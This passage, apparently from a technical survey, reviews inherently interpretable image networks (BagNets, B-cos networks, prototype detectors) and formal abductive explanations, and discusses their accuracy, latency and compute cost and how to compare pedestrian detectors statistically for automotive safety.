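On ImageNet, this lowers accuracy less than one might expect. With 33-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6 percent of images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 percent, which matches AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. However, BagNets are slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink the image less between layers.

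Classifying ImageNet images may not require much information about how their parts are arranged. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that preserved textures but destroyed overall shapes, the accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. Good results on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that a BagNet would perform well on images of a crowded pavement.

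The patch scores can expose shortcuts. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They also mistook cucumber for a Granny Smith apple, and the highest-scoring patches showed green, apple-like edges. In both cases a person had to look at the patches and guess what they had in common, because φ is still a deep network.

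Medical results suggest that small patches are enough when lesions are small. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) compared BagNet with ResNet-50 on photographs of the retina. In grading diabetic eye disease, BagNet was 85.9 percent accurate and ResNet-50 was 85.7 percent accurate. In grading macular degeneration, which can involve larger lesions, BagNet was 74.5 percent accurate and ResNet-50 was 78.2 percent accurate.

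The researchers then added an attention layer, which lets each position use information from others nearby. This raised BagNet's accuracy on macular degeneration to 76.8 percent but weakened the explanation, because a local score no longer depends only on the patch where the map displays it. The output is still an exact average of the local scores.

Small patches can also fix a flaw in prototype networks, where a displayed match may depend on pixels far outside the rectangle that marks it. *This actually looks like that* (2024) puts a BagNet backbone under a prototype layer, so that each prototype corresponds to a small region of fixed size.

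### The B-cos transform

B-cos networks keep the large receptive fields of ordinary networks, and their output is still an exact sum of input contributions. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced them, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended them to most of the common image architectures.

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales its weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and then multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between input and weights:

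$$f(x) = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\;|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

With B = 1, the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. With B = 2, the usual choice, the unit responds less to any input that points in a different direction from its weights.

Take a unit with two inputs and weights ŵ = (0.8, 0.6). The inputs (4, 3) and (1, 7) give the following outputs:

| Input | Cosine | Output, B = 1 | Contributions | Output, B = 2 | Contributions |
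|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.20 + 1.80 | 5.00 | 3.20 + 1.80 |
| (1, 7) | 0.71 | 5.00 | 0.80 + 4.20 | 3.54 | 0.57 + 2.97 |

The linear unit gives the same output for both inputs. The B = 2 unit gives its full response only to (4, 3), which points in the same direction as its weights.

The contributions add up because, once the input is known, the cosine is just a number. For (1, 7) the unit multiplies its weights by 0.71, which gives (0.57, 0.42), and then behaves like a linear unit with those weights. The same holds for a whole layer. If a_j is the input to layer j, the layer computes W̃_j(a_j) a_j, where each row of the matrix W̃_j is a weight vector multiplied by its own cosine factor. A stack of L layers is then a product of matrices, which collapses into one:

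$$y = \tilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\tilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution of input i to output c is the entry of W(x) in row c and column i, multiplied by x_i. Adding the contributions of a pixel's colour channels gives one number per pixel, and these numbers sum to the network's output for class c before it is converted to a probability.

### Why the matrix should resemble the object

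The output of a network built from ReLU units, the most common kind, is also an exact sum. For each input, it equals a linear function of that input plus a remainder from constants called biases. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the B-cos design to graph networks, notes that the weights of this linear function do not generally align with the input. When they don't, the map of contributions is correct but looks like noise.

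B-cos training is meant to produce readable weights. Since ŵ has length 1, a unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. For the input (1, 7) the limit is 7.07, and the unit in the example reaches half of it. A deep network reaches its limit only if the units in every layer reach theirs. The training loss rewards a large output for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. A larger B strengthens this effect by further reducing the output of poorly aligned units.

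The experimental evidence matters more than this argument, which describes what training favours but does not guarantee the result. Later work also weakened one of the argument's premises, because most current B-cos networks contain normalisation layers that rescale each unit's output and so cancel the effect of fixing the weights' length.

Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the right photograph. An even spread would score 11 percent. The built-in maps of a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2 percent. Integrated gradients scored 57.5 percent on the same network and 26.9 percent on an ordinary ResNet-50. The test does not measure faithfulness directly, since a map that accurately showed the network using a neighbouring photograph would score lower.

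To keep the sum complete, the designers remove the biases, which in some of their small test networks accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes. They also give each pixel six values instead of three, adding 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b to the usual red, green and blue. Otherwise a black pixel would be all zeros and could never contribute, so a pedestrian's black coat would be invisible in every map. The map is still incomplete for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches linked by attention. They add a learned code for each patch's position, and the map leaves out that code's contribution.

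A complete map can still be hard to read. Some B-cos networks learned to assign large positive contributions for every class to the edges of the image, then used the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, but users could learn little about the object from them. Böhle and colleagues solved this by changing the training targets to make the network less likely to collect negative evidence.

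### Accuracy, and converting networks that already exist

Because training a large network from scratch is expensive, *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts pretrained ones. It first rewrites a pretrained network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, which leaves its outputs unchanged. It then sets B to 2, deletes the biases and continues training to recover the lost accuracy. Deleting the biases also improves readability. On a converted ResNet-18, the grid score was 47.2 percent with biases and 87.6 percent without them, at almost the same accuracy.

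The table combines the two groups' results on ImageNet, as percentages of images for which the network's first guess was correct:

| Backbone | Ordinary | B-cos, from scratch | B-cos, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, long training | 80.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, long training | 82.5 | 77.5 | not reported |
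| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

With standard training, B-cos convolutional networks trained from scratch lose between 0.2 and 2.0 points of accuracy. The loss is larger where the ordinary network performs best. ConvNeXt-Tiny loses 5.0 points, which Böhle and colleagues attribute partly to a training procedure tuned for the ordinary version. That is plausible, but a carmaker choosing a backbone today would still have to weigh the loss. Small B-cos transformers lose up to 10.3 points, while some large ones lose almost nothing.

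Converted networks were more accurate than their ordinary originals on five of the twelve backbones that Arya and colleagues tested. However, the converted networks had up to 90 further passes through the training data and the originals had none, so this does not show that interpretability improves accuracy. Converting a ResNet-50 that had undergone long training lowered its accuracy from 80.9 to 77.3 percent. The paper reports this as a gain of 1.4 points over B-cos training from scratch, but it compares the result with the standard B-cos network, at 75.9 percent, and not the long-trained one, which had already reached 79.5.

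Converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, on average 5.2 times faster and up to 9 times faster. The average covers only ten of the twelve backbones, because the two largest transformers with a convolutional first stage never matched that accuracy. It also leaves out the time spent training the original networks, which is fair only if pretrained networks are already available.

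The researchers also converted a version of CLIP, so that its maps explain how well an image matches a phrase. The converted model stayed closer to the original's accuracy than an existing B-cos network with a single linear layer attached.

### Chest X-rays, and the missing detector

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) converted several backbones into B-cos networks that recognise pneumonia and other findings. Converting ResNet-50 lowered accuracy on pneumonia from 83.5 to 80.5 percent but raised the share of pneumonia cases found from 50.6 to 74.8 percent.

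The researchers present the second change as an advantage, but it depends on how they trained the networks. Both figures come from networks that were shown pneumonia cases more often than they occur. Without that adjustment, the B-cos network was 84.1 percent accurate and found 55.6 percent of cases, compared with 83.4 and 56.1 percent for the ordinary network. The extra cases therefore came mostly from a different balance between misses and false alarms. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is better evidence of a real benefit. It was 87.7 percent for B-cos and 83.5 percent for the ordinary network when training included heavily altered copies of the images, but the two were level without them.

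The exact maps contained a grid pattern that would distract a radiologist. The pattern came from layers that shrink the image by skipping every other position, and it appeared in the maps because they were faithful. Blurring before skipping removed it. On a second dataset with 14 kinds of finding, however, the blurring lowered the ResNet-50's mean average precision, a summary of how well it ranks positive cases, from 53.5 to 47.8 percent, below the ordinary network's 50.6 percent.

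Doctors had drawn boxes around the diseased areas, so the researchers could check whether the evidence lay inside them. In the pneumonia images, an average box contained 24.1 percent of the positive contributions, compared with 17.6 percent for a Grad-CAM map of the same B-cos network. But when the researchers kept only the brightest areas of each map and measured their overlap with the boxes, Grad-CAM scored 17.3 percent and the exact map 4.7 percent. Neither result shows which map is more faithful. Much of the evidence lay outside any given box, where the network may have used a shortcut or a real sign of disease that the doctors left unmarked.

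Nobody appears to have published a B-cos object detector or segmentation network yet. Recent work has extended B-cos networks to other tasks, such as image generation in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025). The exact decomposition applies to any output, so it would also work for a detector. An engineer could then split the low confidence at a missed pedestrian's position into exact input contributions. It is less certain that the contributions to a box's size would be readable, because the argument for alignment assumes a loss that rewards large outputs, and the correct width is not necessarily large.

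### A sum that holds for one image

W(x) depends on x, so the contributions need not predict what happens when the image changes. In the two-input example, the first input contributes 0.57 to the output of 3.54, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 1.02, to 2.52. The drop is larger than the contribution because removing the first input also changes the angle between the input vector and the weights, and therefore the factor applied to the second input.

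The exact split is also not unique. Multiplying each input by the unit's gradient, instead of by its entry in W(x), gives contributions of 1.06 and 2.47, which also add up to 3.54. Both maps are complete and come from the network's own arithmetic, but one gives the first input nearly twice as much credit as the other. An exact map therefore can't replace editing the image and running the network again. BagNets are better in this respect, because a patch keeps its score whatever surrounds it.

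The network computes a different matrix for a slightly noisier copy of a photograph, so an exact contribution map for the original proves nothing about the copy. A claim about every image in a set needs a proof that covers the whole set.

An exact attribution map, like any other, does not show what the network recognised in a region. To investigate this, Böhle and colleagues applied the same decomposition to units inside the network and found some that responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks or faces with headgear across changes in colour, size and pose. They chose these descriptions by looking at the images that activated each unit most. *COMIX* (2025) builds prototype explanations on a B-cos network, so users can compare the highlighted pixels with training examples.

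## Latency, labelling and fair comparison

A car's detector has to finish processing one camera image before the next arrives, so any explanation it computes on the road has to fit into the same few milliseconds. Interpretable designs may also need more labels, training runs and tuning. Developers have to establish that a difference in accuracy is real before they weigh it against these demands.

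### How much arithmetic an explanation adds

CSPP, Feifel's first prototype detector, turns an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels into a grid of 256 by 512 latent vectors with 256 numbers each. Comparing every vector with four prototypes takes

$$256 \times 512 \times 256 \times 4 = 134{,}217{,}728$$

multiply-adds. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition, the usual unit for a network's workload. The count leaves out some subtractions, but engineers can avoid most of them by expanding the squared distance between a latent vector z and a prototype p:

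$$\|z - p\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\, z \cdot p + \|p\|^2$$

The middle term is an ordinary network layer, which helps if a car's specialised chip has no built-in distance operation.

PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists 4.09 billion multiply-adds for a ResNet-50 backbone and an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The street image has 41.8 times as many pixels, and a convolutional network's computation grows in proportion to the pixel count, so the backbone needs about 171 billion multiply-adds. The four prototypes increase that total by 0.08 percent.

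Their true share is even smaller. *Center and Scale Prediction* (Liu, Hasan and Liao, 2019) describes CSP, the ordinary detector on which CSPP is based. After the backbone, CSP uses a 3×3 convolution to reduce 768 channels to 256. CSPP keeps this layer, which alone takes 232 billion multiply-adds at this resolution.

The cost of a prototype layer grows with the number of positions, channels and prototypes. The table gives the extra work for one street image, calculated in the same way:

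| Explanation | Extra multiply-adds, billions | Backbone passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 prototypes | 0.13 | 0.0008 |
| 100 prototypes | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 prototypes | 67 | 0.39 |
| 4,741 concepts | 159 | 0.93 |
| Segmentation head with one 3 by 3 layer | 77 | 0.45 |
| Gradient map for one detection | about 171 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | about 17,000 | 100 |
| D-RISE, 1,000 masks | about 171,000 | 1,000 |

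Soria and colleagues call ten prototypes per class standard, which would give a detector with ten kinds of road user 100 prototypes. The rows with 2,000 prototypes and 4,741 concepts use the counts from the bird and ImageNet classifiers described earlier. Those classifiers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where 2,000 prototypes of this length would add only 0.6 percent to the backbone's computation, but the street grid has 2,675 times as many positions. The segmentation row assumes a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels, and the gradient rows assume that a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass.

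Memory use also grows with the number of prototypes. At 32 bits per number, the similarity maps for four prototypes fill about 2 megabytes and those for 2,000 fill about 1 gigabyte, unless the software discards each map after using it. Gradient methods need memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. PromptLayer, a software vendor, lists 11.1 million such values for ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels. Scaled to the street image, that is about 460 million values, which fill nearly a gigabyte at 16 bits each.

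### From arithmetic to milliseconds

Counting operations can badly underestimate the running time of a small layer. The CSPP paper reports no running times, but Liu and colleagues timed CSP with and without a similar addition, the layer that corrects the centre of each box. On images of 480 by 640 pixels, this layer accounts for less than 0.02 percent of the multiply-adds, yet it raised the time per image from 58.2 to 59.6 milliseconds, or 2.4 percent. Most of a small layer's running time tends to go on moving data rather than calculating. A prototype layer may therefore add a few percent to the running time, which is still a small increase.

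*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) presents the first standardised public benchmark for the speed of perception networks in cars. It sends images to two of its three test networks at 15 per second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per image. It scores the 99.9th percentile of the running time instead of the average, which would hide rare delays. At 15 images per second, a delay that affects one image in a thousand occurs about once a minute. A prototype layer does the same work for every image, so it should add little to these delays. The software that removes overlapping boxes is a likelier cause, since it has more boxes to process in a crowded scene.

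Even without prototypes, CSP took 0.33 seconds to process a full-size street image on 2019 hardware, about five times the benchmark's interval. It would have needed a faster chip or a smaller image to meet that interval.

Most latency measurements on current embedded hardware are for small ordinary detectors. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) reports 10.3 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin, Nvidia's computer for robots and vehicles. With a 30-frame-per-second camera, that leaves about 23 milliseconds per frame for everything else, including an explanation. The paper also confirms that latency does not follow the operation count.

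Embedded chips gain much of their speed by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which could hurt prototype detectors especially. In Feifel's later design, the distances that separate people from background apparently lie between about 2.42 and 2.44. If software divided the distances from zero to 2.44 into 256 levels, those between 2.42 and 2.44 would cover about two levels. Engineers can keep the head at higher precision, as the speed-sign detector does for its outputs on one of the Jetson's accelerators, but they would still have to remeasure the miss rate after conversion.

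### Post-hoc explanations on the road and in the laboratory

A gradient map needs a separate backward pass for each detection. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a paper on mobile phone networks, estimates that a built-in attention explanation typically adds less than 10 percent to running time, whereas integrated gradients multiply running time by the number of steps.

Some post-hoc methods are quick. *MIRROR* (2026), a radiology system running on an ordinary processor, took about 100 milliseconds to make a prediction and another 36 to 41 to locate the evidence, which left the predictions unchanged. These are averages over 24 examinations, too few to reveal rare delays. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) warns that its timings, measured on a development machine, do not predict latency on the small chip for which it selects explanations.

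Perturbation methods are far too slow for a moving car. In *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024) ran D-RISE with 1,000 masks on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and it took 40 to 277 seconds, depending on the detector and the driving video. Their faster method, INCX, computes one D-RISE map, then moves and rescales it as tracking software follows the object. INCX was more than 100 times faster in only one of their 12 comparisons, although they call it real-time and two orders of magnitude faster in most cases. Even in its best time, 1.06 seconds, a camera running at 15 frames per second records 16 frames and a car at 30 km/h travels almost 9 metres.

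INCX also assumes that objects are rigid and do not rotate, which does not fit a walking pedestrian well. It moves the old map along with the box, which assumes that the detector still relies on the same parts of the object, but an engineer may want the map in order to find out whether it does. INCX does check that the pixels it selects are sufficient for the detection.

A safety argument often doesn't depend on how quickly explanations can be produced while driving. D-RISE takes 170 seconds per image, so one GPU can explain 500 validation images in a day. After an accident, investigators can explain a stored image without time pressure, provided that they also have the exact network the car ran. If that was a converted 8-bit version, they should use it, since a gradient map of the original 32-bit network explains a slightly different detector. Built-in explanations have a decisive speed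 advantage only where another system has to act on them immediately, such as a monitor that compares body parts with boxes in every frame. Formal explanations could hardly serve that purpose yet, since even the fastest in *Beyond L2* take about 0.07 seconds, which is all the time available per frame at 15 frames per second.

### Labels, retraining and new backbones

Feifel's prototypes need no labels beyond the boxes that any pedestrian detector requires, but body-part concepts need additional ones. If a training set contains 20,000 pedestrians and outlining one body part takes 30 seconds, outlining four parts on each pedestrian takes about 670 hours. If the developers later add "wheelchair", someone has to go through the images again. Post-hoc methods do not need these extra labels for training but may need them for analysis. For example, an engineer who wants to hide every leg has to know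 where the legs are.

Synthetic images, which Feifel and colleagues used to teach body parts, reduce the work of drawing labels but cost money. Shojaei and colleagues bought a synthetic dataset for their benchmark and had to decide which features were worth paying for. Their other dataset consists of real images, and settling the legal details of its licence took months even though both sides wanted an agreement.

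Training also takes a lot of compute. Shojaei and colleagues needed about a day and a half on eight H100 GPUs, or 12 GPU-days, to train one ordinary detector on 8-megapixel images. CSPP also requires choosing the number of prototypes and the weights of two extra loss terms. Trying three values of each setting in every combination would take 27 training runs, or 324 GPU-days at that rate. Feifel and colleagues didn't run such a search and chose one and four prototypes arbitrarily, so their results may understate what the design can achieve.

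Developers have to repeat much of this work when a better backbone appears. Concept labels remain valid because they describe the images, but prototypes are positions in one latent space, so developers have to learn and inspect them again. D-RISE works on the new detector without changes. Even an ordinary network can be hard to move into a car. Shojaei and colleagues had to modify the code of one driving network from 2022, and several of the libraries it depended on, to convert it into a portable format. They also note that carmakers cannot adopt the newest models at once, because vehicles take years to develop and models need safety verification. An interpretable version that arrives a year after the ordinary one may have to compete with the next backbone.

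### What to hold constant

A fair comparison uses the same number of GPUs and images per GPU for both detectors, as well as the same backbone, pretraining and training images. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Adapted Center and Scale Prediction*, trained CSP with six different arrangements of GPUs and images per GPU. The miss rate ranged from 11.3 to 27.8 percent, and training eventually broke down in four of the six arrangements. Eight images per step gave 11.6 percent when spread over four GPUs and 16.1 percent on a single GPU. Both this 4.5-point gap and the full range are larger than the 2.8 points that separate CSPP from the published CSP.

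Small adjustments also affect the results. In Wang and Zhang's improved version, setting the width of every box to 0.40 times its height instead of 0.41 lowered the miss rate from 10.3 to 10.0 percent. If a team makes a dozen such adjustments to its new design and copies the baseline from an old paper, it will probably find an improvement. Both designs should get the same number of trials, and the final test should use images that played no part in choosing settings, thresholds or saved copies of the network.

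A fair comparison should also account for running time. If an interpretable design needs 45 percent more computation for a segmentation head, it should be compared with an ordinary detector that uses the same extra computation for a larger backbone. A larger backbone can improve accuracy considerably. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on another street benchmark, replacing a small backbone with ResNet-50 raised the time per image from 32 to 58 milliseconds and lowered the miss rate from 8.3 to 4.6 percent.

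Training is partly random, so one run of each design is weak evidence. When Feifel and colleagues trained an ordinary detector with CSP's ResNet-50 backbone 11 times, its miss rate averaged 11.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.7 to 11.3. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points between runs, and about 0.63 points for the difference between two single runs. CSPP's advantage of 1.1 points over its simplified baseline is 1.8 times that second figure, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Researchers would need about 13 runs of each design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

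The measure should also reflect danger. In the same experiments, the MDLA backbone had a lower average miss rate on the standard benchmark than FPN, a ResNet-50 variant (10.5 percent against 11.6). FPN did better on foreground FLAMRg, the measure for clearly visible people close to the car, with 1.9 percent against 2.8 for MDLA. However, the confidence intervals touch, because there were only 348 such people and each miss changes the rate by 0.29 points.

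Developers can instead keep all the pedestrians and give each a weight w for the danger of missing them. This also makes the result noisier. The weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 500 of 10,000 pedestrians get a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 3,500. Developers should fix the weights before they see the results, so that they can't choose weights that favour their design.

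### Deciding whether 1.73 and 1.92 percent differ

In one of the comparisons by Feifel, the ordinary detector CSOS missed 1.73 percent of foreground pedestrians and the concept-based CPD missed 1.92 percent. Suppose that each rate came from its own independent sample of 10,000 pedestrians, with 173 and 192 misses. The standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0173 \times 0.9827 + 0.0192 \times 0.9808}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0019$$

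or 0.19 percentage points, which is also the size of the difference. Two equally good detectors would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. With the 2,083 pedestrians in the actual validation set, the difference is less than half a standard error.

This does not show that using concepts causes no loss of accuracy. With 10,000 pedestrians in each sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.18 points in favour of the concept-based detector to 0.56 points against it. A developer who wants to claim that a design causes no important loss of accuracy should state the largest acceptable loss in advance, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

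Treating the samples as independent also wastes information, because both detectors saw the same people. Most missed pedestrians are probably hard for both. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, ignores the people whom both detectors found or both missed. If b people were missed only by the concept-based detector and c only by the ordinary one, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

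A value beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant. With 192 and 173 misses, b − c is always 19, but the evidence depends on how many misses the detectors share:

| Shared misses | b | c | z | Pedestrians needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 173 | 1.0 | 79,000 |
| 100 | 92 | 73 | 1.5 | 36,000 |
| 150 | 42 | 23 | 2.4 | 14,000 |

The last column gives the approximate sample size needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19 points. The same two percentages can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence. Readers cannot tell which from a table of miss rates, so researchers should publish the result for each pedestrian.

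Even these sample sizes are too small, because pedestrians in one scene share the same light, weather and camera. If each scene contains ten pedestrians and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the required number almost doubles. Consecutive video frames make the problem worse because they show the same pedestrians again. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole scenes instead of individual pedestrians when they estimate uncertainty.

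A paired test compares two particular trained networks, which suits an assessor who has to approve the weights for one car. A general claim that concept-based design reduces accuracy, or that it does not, also requires repeated training runs of both designs.

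## Proving that an explanation is sufficient

Even a well-designed accuracy comparison covers only the images in its sample. An abductive explanation comes with a proof that the facts it lists are enough to determine the network's output, and that proof also covers images no camera has taken.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, give a compact definition. Let N be a network, v an input with features v₁ to v_m, and c the class that N assigns to v. A set E of features explains that output if

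$$\forall x:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow N(x) = c$$

Every input that agrees with v on the features in E then gets the same class as v, whatever values its other features take. In the film-review rule described earlier, the words "very" and "good" form such a set.

The set of all features always passes this test but explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. An explanation is minimal if dropping any one of its features destroys the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network with three binary inputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), fixing the first two inputs guarantees the output but fixing only one of them does not, so that pair is minimal. It is not minimum, because fixing the third input alone also guarantees the output. Someone who saw only the pair might wrongly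 conclude that the third input had no influence.

### Checking a set of pixels with a solver

To test a set of pixels, an engineer gives a solver the network's equations and asks for a counterexample, an image with the same values at those pixels that the network classifies differently. A counterexample shows that the set is insufficient. If the solver proves that none exists, the set is an explanation.

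Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, considered arbitrary changes to the remaining pixels too coarse to be useful, so they let each one change by at most ε:

$$\forall x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for } i \in E \;\text{ and }\; |x_i - v_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin E\big) \Rightarrow N(x) = c$$

The VeriX software goes through an image's pixels one at a time. In a worked example with nine pixels, it first checks whether changing pixel 1 could change the class. The solver finds no counterexample, which would be a slightly altered image that the network classifies differently, so pixel 1 is free to vary from then on. The software next lets pixels 1 and 2 vary together, then pixels 1, 2 and 3, with the same result. When it adds pixel 4, the solver finds a counterexample, so pixel 4 has to stay fixed and becomes part of the explanation. After all nine pixels, the explanation consists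 of pixels 4, 5 and 8. VeriX also provides the counterexample for each of these three pixels.

The explanation depends on the order in which VeriX checks the pixels. It starts with those that affect the network's confidence least when changed alone. On the MNIST handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

### Why the proofs are slow

Checking that an explanation is sufficient is hard because of the network's ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units are active, the network is a linear function and the check is easy. But 20 units can have about a million on-off patterns, and any of them may contain a counterexample. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

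Wu and colleagues therefore used very small networks for their main results. The table also includes a larger network, which they analyzed with a faster but incomplete solver. An incomplete solver sometimes cannot decide whether a counterexample exists. When that happens, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation, so the explanation stays valid but may be larger than necessary.

| Images | Network | Solver | ε | Time per image |
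|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784 pixels | Two hidden layers of 10 units | Complete | 5% | 175 seconds |
| Traffic signs, 1,024 pixels | Two layers of four filters, then 20 units | Complete | 0.5% | 854 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 106,416 ReLU units | Incomplete | 3% | 8,770 seconds |

On the largest network, each check took about 8.5 seconds. A street image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels would need about 2.1 million checks. Even if each still took 8.5 seconds, one explanation would take about 207 days.

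The guarantees are also narrower than they look in the pictures. For traffic signs, the average explanation contained 357 pixels, and the proof lets every other pixel change by up to 0.5 percent of the brightness range, just over one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The proof does not show that the class would stay the same against a different background. The explanation also depends largely on the choice of ε. For one handwritten zero, the explanation at an ε of 1 percent contained no pixels, because no change that small to any combination of pixels could alter the class.

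Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a heuristic method that selects image segments estimated to be almost sufficient for the prediction. They pasted the selected segments onto other images from the same collection. With 1,000 pastings per image, the prediction stayed the same for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations. This is good evidence against relying on Anchors, but the 100 percent that the paper lists for VeriX is not from the same test, since it applies only to changes within ε.

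Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. The proof guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. The explanations included the centreline and, in some images, an area of bare tarmac beside it, probably because the network has to detect both where the line is and where it is not. The proof assumes that the pixels in the explanation stay exactly the same, but weather changes the brightness of all pixels. The proof therefore does not support their suggestion that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, would not compromise taxiing.

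### Freeing many pixels at once

A later version, VeriX+, produces smaller explanations in less time, according to *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). VeriX+ tests pixels in batches instead of one at a time but still works through them in order.

Testing every pixel separately on parallel processors and then freeing all those that pass would save more time, but it is unsound. Suppose a network outputs "pedestrian" whenever at least one of two pixels is bright, and both are bright. Each pixel passes the test because darkening it alone does not change the output, but freeing both allows both to go dark, which does change it.

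Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid this error by adding up the worst effects of all the pixels they want to free. For each rival class k, their software computes a linear upper bound on the rival's lead over the winning class c. It can then safely free a set A of pixels if

$$\max_{k \neq c}\Big(b_k + \sum_{j \in A} g_{kj}\Big) \le 0$$

Here b_k is the bound on rival k's lead for the original image, normally negative, and g_kj is the most that changing pixel j could add to that bound. Suppose there is only one rival, with b = −10, and four pixels could add 1, 2, 3 and 6. The software can free the first three together because the bound would rise only to −4. Freeing all four would raise it to +2, which is inconclusive. Finding the largest set that works for every rival is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves packing as many items as possible without exceeding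 several weight limits.

FAME frees one batch of pixels, recalculates the bounds over a smaller set of possible images, and repeats. It runs on graphics processors, unlike the exact solver behind VeriX. Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+. They also report the first abductive explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. Exact methods are too slow for that network. Because the linear bounds overestimate a pixel's effect on the output, FAME may keep pixels that an exact solver would free. The researchers estimate how many by searching for counterexamples that show a remaining pixel is necessary.

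### Ruling out one dangerous mistake

A sufficient set protects an output against every rival class, but some confusions are far more dangerous than others. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) give the example that mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is less serious than mistaking it for a 60 km/h speed limit. Their software, ViTaX, lets the user choose the rival class. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score, then looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can change by ε without the rival scoring higher than the correct class.

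ViTaX varies the named pixels and keeps the others fixed, which is the reverse of an abductive explanation. The result is an "even if" statement that the network will not mistake the stop sign for a 60 km/h sign even if the named pixels change by ε. This does not prove that the named pixels suffice for the answer "stop", and in the version the researchers tested, it does not rule out a change to a third class.

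ViTaX needs only about ten solver calls for 784 pixels because it repeatedly halves the range it searches. It took 12 seconds per digit, compared with 700 for VeriX, and 47 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 1,536. ViTaX is faster, but it proves something different from VeriX. The paper also scores smaller sets of pixels as better. A smaller set may be easier to read, but a larger one gives a stronger guarantee because more pixels can change at once.

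The paper also reports results in under 70 seconds for larger digit-classification networks, the largest with 693,802 parameters. These results use the CP-Star solver, which comes from work on probabilistic robustness, so they are probably highly likely to hold rather than certain. They should not count as proofs in a safety argument unless the developer can show that they are certain. Even the largest network has less than a thirtieth of the parameters of the ResNet-50 backbone in Feifel's early prototype detector.

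### From pixels to prototype similarities

A list of several hundred pixels is also hard to interpret. In November 2025, Soria and colleagues proposed starting from the similarity scores in a prototype network instead. These scores measure how strongly each prototype matches the image, and the final decision depends only on them. If a few of the scores are enough to guarantee the class, they form what Soria and colleagues call an abductive latent explanation, which is expressed in terms that the designers intended people to read.

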